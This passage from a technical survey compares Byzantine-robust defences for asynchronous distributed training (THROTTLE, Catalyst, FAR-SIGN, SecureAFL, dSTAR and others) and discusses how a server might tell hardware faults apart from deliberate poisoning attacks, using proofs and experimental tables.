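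Every term shrinks as T grows, so no error like A₁ remains. Without Byzantine updates, c is 0 and the rate matches the best possible for asynchronous training. With p = 20% and 30 workers, cm is about 11, ignoring the proof's large constants. The second term is then about 3.4 times as large as without Byzantine updates, and the server needs about 12 times as many updates to compensate.

The proof also requires all workers to draw from the same data and the delays to be independent of the examples. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem does not cover the experiments.

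#### The tests

Dahan and Levy trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In one test, eight of 17 workers were Byzantine, but they sent a minority of the updates. Weighted rules were consistently more accurate than unweighted ones, and the trimming step could improve them further. Ordinary and double momentum both beat plain SGD, but double momentum did only about as well as ordinary momentum, so the theoretical advantage of using the whole history did not appear in practice.

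The tests may also have been slightly easier than stated. Otsuka and colleagues reused the published code and found that rounding reduces a nominal 40% share of Byzantine updates to one in three.

### Giving repeated gradients less weight

Otsuka and colleagues designed THROTTLE to defend against attackers that flood the server with gradients. It works in rounds, and each round ends when every worker has reported at least once. Within a round, a worker's first gradient has weight 1/m, its second 1/q, its third 1/q² and so on, for some q above 1. A worker's total weight in a round is therefore at most 1/m + 1/(q − 1), however many gradients it sends. The server applies each gradient on arrival. It uses centred clipping for first gradients, with the average from the previous round as the centre, and ordinary clipping for the rest. At the end of a round, the server sends every worker the current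 model and discards unfinished work.

In tests on handwritten digits with five malicious workers out of 20, THROTTLE stayed highly accurate when the attackers sent up to 94% of all updates. It also beat Dahan and Levy's method with the geometric median under the A Little Is Enough attack. Under the Fall of Empires attack, it reached only about 60% accuracy, while BASGDm reached 96%. Otsuka and colleagues attribute the gap to THROTTLE's lack of momentum.

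They also compared the methods without attackers, on a least-squares problem with 40 workers and 32,000 gradients for each method. To isolate the cost of waiting and weighting, they replaced the robust rules of the other methods with averages:

| Method | Final gap to the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| THROTTLE, q = 1.5 | 0.000003 |
| THROTTLE, q = 1.1 | 0.000007 |
| Plain asynchronous SGD | 0.00014 |
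| Synchronous SGD | 0.0035 |
| BASGDm, 10 buffers | 0.0070 |
| BASGD, 10 buffers | 0.0089 |
| Dahan and Levy | 0.018 |

For the same amount of computation, the two older defences made less progress than waiting for every worker. This result comes from one problem with a convex loss, but it suggests that these defences can lose the benefit of asynchrony.

THROTTLE's theorem guarantees nothing at the settings used in these tests. It leaves an error proportional to G²r²/(q − 1)², where G is now the greatest length of any loyal gradient, multiplied by a factor that falls when fast workers contribute more. With five attackers among 20 workers, this error is at least 12G² for q = 1.1 and 2.4G² for q = 1.5, up to a constant, even though the squared length of the gradient can never exceed G².

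As the algorithm is written, a round cannot end until every worker has reported. If one worker crashes or refuses to reply, the weights of all the others shrink toward zero and training stops. A timer like BASGD's would probably fix this.

### Comparing gradients from the same model

Buffers mix gradients from different versions of the model, which increases their spread. Catalyst, the method in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, compares only updates that workers computed on the same version:

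1. The server waits for updates from 2r + 1 different workers on its latest model. Workers that have already replied wait too.
2. It groups these updates by the angles between them and keeps the largest group.
3. It shortens long updates to the median length, averages the group and sends out the new model.
4. When a late update arrives for one of the last few versions, the server groups it with the earlier updates for that version. If it fits, the server includes it in the next step with a weight that falls with its age.

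Late workers get the newest model at once, and their work is not wasted.

The paper tested Catalyst with 40 workers, 10 of them malicious, whose data differed. The table gives the accuracy after a fixed training time:

| Method | Digits, no attack | Digits, −10g | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, −10g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 62% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Kardam | 92% | 36% | 65% | 10% |
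| BASGD | 67% | 82% | 43% | 39% |
| Catalyst | 89% | 92% | 65% | 69% |

Some results are better under attack than without one, probably because the settings changed. With r = 0, under the rules for choosing settings, BASGD used a single buffer and Catalyst could update after two replies. The comparison under attack is therefore more informative.

The paper states that Catalyst needs only 2r + 1 workers in total. That is enough if the attackers keep replying. If all r attackers stay silent, only r + 1 workers remain and the server never collects 2r + 1 updates. Catalyst therefore needs at least 3r + 1 workers to tolerate silent attackers, the same number as Kardam. In the test above, the 30 loyal workers could supply the 21 updates.

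Gao and colleagues classify a newer method, PoiSAFL, as semi-asynchronous, like Catalyst, because its server also waits for a batch of delayed updates.

### Asking each worker for a slope

The server can also limit the damage by asking for less information. Paul, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates*, propose FAR-SIGN, in which a worker receives the model and a direction a, and returns one number, the slope of the loss along a. For each worker and direction, the server keeps a running average y of the slopes. When a reply arrives, it does two things:

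1. It moves the model a fixed distance along a, forwards if y is negative and backwards if y is positive.
2. It moves y a little toward the new slope.

The server uses only the sign of y, so a reply of a billion moves the model no further than a reply of one. The averaging is necessary because a single noisy slope can have the wrong sign. For example, if the measured slope is −1 three times out of four and +5 otherwise, the true slope is +0.5, but most single measurements are negative.

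Paul and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the directions are the individual model parameters and fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. Its average length falls almost as fast as T^(−1/4), which corresponds to 1/√T for the squared length, and no error like A₁ remains. The loyal averages approach the true slopes, so attackers eventually can't disguise false values as noise. However, the bound's constant grows with the number of directions per worker raised to the power 1.5, and that power is about 22 million for the small network in their tests. Giving each worker a single direction would save memory, but the server would then need more workers than the model has parameters.

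For the tests, Paul and colleagues used 51 workers, 12 of them malicious, to classify handwritten digits. Workers estimated slopes from loss values alone, by nudging 64 parameters up and down. The rival methods also used loss values and combined BASGD's buffering, with 25 buffers, with standard robust rules. The table gives the seconds each needed to reach 85% accuracy:

| Attack | FAR-SIGN | Fastest buffered rival |
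|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 417 |
| A Little Is Enough | 70 | 604 |
| Random noise | 35 | 446 |
| Constant vector | 51 | 480 |
| Reversed sign | 120 | 566 |

FAR-SIGN was faster because it changed only 64 parameters at a time, whereas the competing methods rebuilt and combined whole gradients with 79,510 entries. The two approaches needed a similar number of loss evaluations. The simulation had no delays, so the advantage does not come from tolerating slow workers. FAR-SIGN's best accuracy was 89.6%, while THROTTLE and BASGDm, which use ordinary gradients, reached 99% on the same digits with a different network.

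The proof assumes that every worker is equally likely to send the next reply. When this is not true, Paul and colleagues suggest giving frequent senders proportionally smaller steps. Without that correction, a fast enough attacker could account for more than half of the steps, each as long as a loyal worker's.

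## Accidents and attacks compared: measured damage and whether one fault model should cover both

Yang and Li's definition puts a broken chip and a hostile worker in the same category. Whether that makes sense depends on how much harm each does and how much a defence degrades training when nobody is attacking. Gao and colleagues measured both when they compared their method, SecureAFL, with five other defences.

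### Six defences under the same faults

They trained a classifier of clothing images with 50 workers, 10 of them faulty. Half the images of each class went to one group of workers and the rest to the others, so the workers' data differed. Each worker computed its gradient on a model up to 10 updates old. The table gives the test error, where 90% is no better than guessing:

| Method | No fault | Flipped labels | Reversed gradients | Random noise | Adaptive attack |
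|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12% | 12% | 41% | 52% | 90% |
| Kardam | 17% | 17% | 18% | 15% | 90% |
| BASGD | 14% | 16% | 18% | 73% | 90% |
| Sageflow | 14% | 14% | 16% | 90% | 90% |
| Zeno++ | 17% | 18% | 19% | 17% | 33% |
| AFLGuard | 22% | 27% | 34% | 26% | 35% |
| SecureAFL | 12% | 12% | 13% | 14% | 18% |

A worker with flipped labels trains correctly on wrong data, in which class 0 has become class 9, class 1 has become class 8 and so on. Flipped labels did no measurable harm to undefended training, and every defence except SecureAFL had a higher error than no defence. Results varied by up to about 3 percentage points between runs, so chance may explain Sageflow's 14% error but not AFLGuard's 27%.

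Flipped labels sometimes do damage. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, they raised the error without a defence from 22% to 37%. The error was 29% with SecureAFL and 48% with Sageflow, which again did worse than no defence.

The random noise is much more severe than the errors that Ma and colleagues measured on real faulty machines. The faulty workers send random numbers with a standard deviation of 200 instead of gradients. At the learning rate of 0.01, one such message moves each parameter by about 2, which is larger than most weights in a small network.

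BASGD's 73% under noise is surprising, because Yang and Li found that it trained well under their own random disturbance. The number of buffers may explain the difference, since a median needs at least 21 buffers to withstand ten faulty workers.

Noise can do more damage than an attack that adapts to the defence. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes, undefended training had an error of 61% without faults, 60% under the adaptive attack and 98% under noise. Noise also did more damage than the adaptive attack when the task was to predict a car's steering angle. Both tests used only ten workers, two of them faulty.

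When Gao and colleagues raised the maximum delay above 20 updates, Kardam's error under noise rose sharply until the model did little better than guessing. SecureAFL stayed accurate up to a maximum delay of 50 updates.

SecureAFL has the lowest error, or ties for the lowest, in every column of the table, but Gao and colleagues were testing their own method and chose the settings for the other methods. The comparison is stronger evidence that each defence can fail than of how the defences rank.

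### The case for one worst-case model

If a bug makes a worker send −g, the server receives the same numbers as from an attacker who sends −g. A rule that uses only those numbers must treat the two alike, so knowing that accidents and attacks differ does not help the server handle that message.

A worst-case model also covers faults that nobody has thought of. A defence built only for bit flips in memory, for example, would have missed the more common arithmetic faults.

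The theoretical argument is that worst-case protection may cost nothing extra. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether it is overkill when the faulty workers follow their instructions and only their data are bad. They proved that, with r bad workers out of m, no method of this kind can guarantee a final loss closer to the minimum than about

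(r/m)·ζ²/μ

ζ² measures how much the workers' data differ, and μ measures how quickly the gradient grows with distance from the minimum. A trimmed mean with momentum reaches the same level even when the r workers may send anything. Assuming the milder fault therefore improves the best possible guarantee by at most a constant factor.

The proof of the lower bound resembles the earlier example of two workers whose messages have several possible explanations. It gives the bad workers data that honest ones could hold, so the server cannot tell which workers are honest. The result applies to synchronous training and lets a bad worker hold any data, which allows much worse errors than a few wrong labels.

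Farhadkhani and colleagues also found that the same number of bad examples does more harm when a few workers hold them all than when they are spread across all workers, provided that differences between workers exceed the noise within each one. If a share of every worker's examples is bad, the remaining error depends on ordinary sampling noise and not on ζ².

### What protection costs when nothing is wrong

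Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock (2024), in *dSTAR*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 25 workers, first without faults and then with 35% of the workers Byzantine. The table gives the accuracy:

| Rule | No faults | Fall of Empires | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 94.3% | Failed | Failed |
| Average of the shortest gradients | 94.2% | 93.5% | 41.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 93.7% | 20.5% | 11.9% |
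| Krum | 80.4% | 76.3% | 10.0% |
| dSTAR | 91.2% | 91.1% | 91.6% |

Krum lost 14 points of accuracy even without faults, because it applies one gradient and discards the other 24. dSTAR lost 3 points without faults and no more under attack. Its server averages the first eight gradients that agree well enough with its own gradient on trusted data. In the simulation, dSTAR made an update every 3.8 seconds, compared with 7.6 seconds for rules that wait for every worker.

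If the server had to handle only accidents, it could skip the check and average the first eight gradients. Yan and colleagues point out that in an attack, all eight might come from Byzantine workers. The server gives up the 3 points to protect against that case.

### When plain averaging is enough

Flipped labels can turn a gradient in the wrong direction, but they cannot make it a thousand times too long. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, used this limit to compare averaging with robust rules. Let κ be the greatest distance between a faulty worker's gradient and the true one, ζ the greatest distance between a loyal worker's average gradient and the true one, and p the share of faulty workers. After long training, the average of ‖∇F(w)‖² is at most

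- c·p²κ² if the server averages
- c·ρ²ζ² if it uses a robust rule, where ρ is at least p/(1 − 2p), or 1 if that is smaller

The constant c is the same in both guarantees. With 20% of workers faulty, even the best robust rule has ρ² = 0.11, while p² = 0.04. Averaging therefore has the better guarantee whenever κ is below about 1.7ζ, which means the faulty gradients are not much more unusual than the most unusual loyal one.

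In the experiments, one of ten workers had flipped labels. When all workers had similar data, averaging was clearly the least accurate method for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. When each worker held images of only one digit, averaging was the most accurate, because every honest gradient then looks like an outlier and rules that discard outliers remove whole digits from training. LFighter, a defence built for flipped labels, was among the best methods when the data differed only mildly, but it did worse than averaging when each worker held a single digit.

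This seems to conflict with the result of Farhadkhani and colleagues, but they assume that bad data can push a gradient any distance, so κ is unbounded and averaging has no guarantee. The choice between the two models therefore depends more on how large an error can get than on whether anyone intends it. Hardware errors complicate the choice because a rare exponent flip can cause a very large error, but clipping bounds κ, which is probably enough protection against accidents, though not against attackers.

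Averaging can have a larger advantage when there is no server and each machine combines its model with those of its neighbours. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* that the error of robust rules in this setting depends on the shape of the network, because one faulty machine can be a large share of a small neighbourhood. The error of a weighted average depends only on the faulty share of the whole network. An asynchronous server faces a similar problem, since a worker that supplies few updates overall can still supply most of the latest five.

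### How much an attacker gains by reacting

Farhadkhani and colleagues compared how well a model fits its training data. For new data, the two fault models do come apart. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, measured how much the finished model can change when someone alters a single loyal training example. If the change is small, the model will do about as well on new examples as on the old ones. They analysed a rule that averages the m − r gradients that agree best with each other, and found that faulty workers add instability in proportion to

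- r/(m − r) if the workers only have bad data
- at least √(r/(m − 2r)) if they are Byzantine and make up a third or more of the total

With 30 workers, raising r from 10 to 14 increases the first quantity from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second from 1 to 2.6.

Their proof shows where the extra harm comes from. With 20 loyal workers, ten always sending +1 and ten always sending −1, the true average is 0. Ten Byzantine workers send +2. The server averages the 20 values with the smallest spread, which are the Byzantine values and the +1s, and applies the result, 1.5. If one training example changes so that a loyal worker sends a slightly different value, the Byzantine workers detect the difference and switch to an enormous number. The server then discards their values and the average falls back to almost 0, so one altered example changes the course of the whole training run.

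An accident can produce any single vector that an attacker can, but not in response to a signal. A worker's bad data are fixed before training starts, and a faulty chip cannot react to a signal either. Boudou and colleagues proved the gap only for synchronous training on convex losses, and they have no matching lower bound when fewer than a third of workers are Byzantine, which is where operators of most real systems would hope to be.

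### Separate budgets for slow and Byzantine workers

Instead of counting slow and Byzantine workers together, as Yang and Li do, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Utilizing Redundancy in Cost Functions for Resilience in Distributed Optimization and Learning*, gave them separate budgets. If up to S workers may be slow, the server waits for m − S gradients on the current model and combines them with a robust rule. As many as r of these may be Byzantine, so the loyal ones are a majority only if

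2r + S < m

The server loses one usable gradient to each slow worker and two to each Byzantine worker, because a loyal worker's gradient is needed to outvote the Byzantine one. With 30 workers, the server can tolerate 14 Byzantine workers if nobody is slow, nine if ten others are slow, and four if 20 others are slow. If a single budget covered both slow and Byzantine workers, a median of 30 gradients could tolerate only 14 of them in total.

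The drawback is that the server may never use the slow workers' data. Liu and colleagues' error bound grows with how far the best model moves when the server loses some workers. In the earlier example of ten workers, leaving out the one with unusual data moves the best model from 1 to 0. They also proved that, without Byzantine workers, the server can use late gradients up to a fixed age and reach the same final accuracy, only more slowly.

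Fault-tolerant computing has used such budgets since the 1980s. In *Interactive Consistency with Multiple Failure Modes* (1988), Thambidurai and Park studied computers that must agree on a value and sorted faults into three types. A benign fault is one that every working computer can recognise, such as a missing message. A symmetric fault sends everyone the same wrong value, and an asymmetric fault sends different values to different computers. Agreement despite b benign, s symmetric and a asymmetric faults takes more than 3a + 2s + b computers. A training server is the only recipient of its workers' messages, so asymmetric faults cannot arise, and the remaining 2s + b has the same form as Liu and colleagues' condition.

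Tolerating a benign fault takes fewer extra workers because the other machines can recognise it, whatever caused it. By the same reasoning, the server should need one extra worker to tolerate a gradient full of NaNs, even if an attacker sent it, and two to tolerate a plausible but wrong gradient, even if a faulty chip produced it.

### Four hard cases

If 30 equally fast workers train a model on the loss w²/2, and a defective chip in one of them adds a constant b to every gradient, the model settles at −b/30 instead of 0. An attacker who deliberately adds the same small constant has the same effect. The server should reject both if it can, but the operator still needs to know the cause, to decide whether to replace a chip or look for an intruder. Repeating the computation on another machine exposes the defective chip, but an attacker who recognises the test can pass it by answering correctly.

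If a late gradient is correct, the server can shrink or discard it whatever the reason for the delay. But an attacker can pretend to be slow and send a wrong gradient that passes for a stale one. A worker should therefore count as merely slow only if the server ignores its late gradients or compares them with others computed on the same model, as Catalyst does.

An attacker can deliberately flip bits in a machine's memory without controlling its software, for instance by reading neighbouring memory cells very rapidly. The worker's owner is then innocent and the hardware fault is real, but the attacker chose which bit to flip. A random flip hits the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number one time in 32, so three in a row would all hit it by chance only about once in 33,000 times. However, the server would rarely detect flips of the other bits, because they hardly change the gradient, so the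 accidental flips it did detect would also look targeted. If the attacker flips a bit in the server's own copy of the model, a fault model that counts Byzantine workers does not apply.

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* defines loyalty step by step, so a hacked worker counts as loyal until it sends its first wrong value. Rejecting its gradients before then would only waste good data. But the attacker can make it send wrong values at any step, so a guarantee for the whole run has to include it in r from the start. An operator who finds the intrusion by other means should still remove the machine.

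### Which signs could separate them, and how soon

A single gradient does not reveal its cause, but a series of them may. The figures in this table are rough calculations, explained below:

| Sign | What it can tell apart | What it cannot tell apart | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Random noise from a steady push | A defective circuit from an attacker | 16 to 3,600 |
| Persistence | A single bit flip from a defective part | A defective part from an attacker | About 300 for a fault in 1% of messages |
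| Correlation between workers | Separate faults from a common cause | A shared bug from collusion | One per worker |
| Reaction to the defence | An accident from an attacker who adapts | An accident from an attacker who does not | About 60 per worker |

Suppose a worker's error biases one gradient entry by z standard deviations of the sampling noise. Averaging n messages shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the bias is three times the noise after (3/z)² messages. For the biases that A Little Is Enough permits with 30 workers, that takes 3,600 messages with three attackers, about 200 with six and 16 with twelve. A server that combined evidence from many entries would need fewer messages to detect the bias.

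Deciding what to compare the worker with is harder, because a phone with unusual data also differs from the rest in the same direction every time. Collecting more messages makes the difference clearer without identifying its cause.

**Persistence.** A fault that affects one message in 100 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300 messages. The server needs several more occurrences to see whether the error always takes the same form. An attacker can imitate an intermittent fault by sending bad gradients only occasionally, though this reduces the harm the attack does.

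In a model with 270,000 parameters, two independent random errors are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.002. If two workers' errors have a cosine of 0.5, one message from each is enough to show that the errors have a common cause. Both standard omniscient attacks can be detected this way because every attacker sends the same vector, though attackers can hide the correlation by adding different noise to each copy. A shared software bug would look the same as collusion, and so would two loyal workers with the same unusual data.

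If a worker may be pretending to be slow, the server can check whether its gradients tend to arrive just after the model has moved a long way. Detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 messages. The correlation may still have an innocent cause, such as unusual inputs taking longer to process.

A worker's reaction to a changed clipping limit is the sign closest to intent. The server can change the limit without announcing it and count how many of each worker's gradients fall just below the new one. An attacker who wants the greatest permitted effect has to follow the limit, which a chip's errors will not do. If 30% of the suspect's gradients fall just below the limit, compared with 10% for other workers, about 60 messages from each will usually show the difference. The comparison has to cover the same period, because a new limit also changes the model's path and therefore every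 worker's gradients. An attacker can avoid detection by not reacting, but then it gives up the advantage on which Boudou and colleagues' proof depends.

Testing many workers produces false alarms. If the server flags any worker that is three standard errors from normal, it will flag at least one of 30 loyal workers in about 8% of testing rounds. The time needed to collect enough messages for a test depends on the system. A GPU that sends a gradient every second supplies 200 messages in under four minutes, while a phone that trains once a night needs more than six months.
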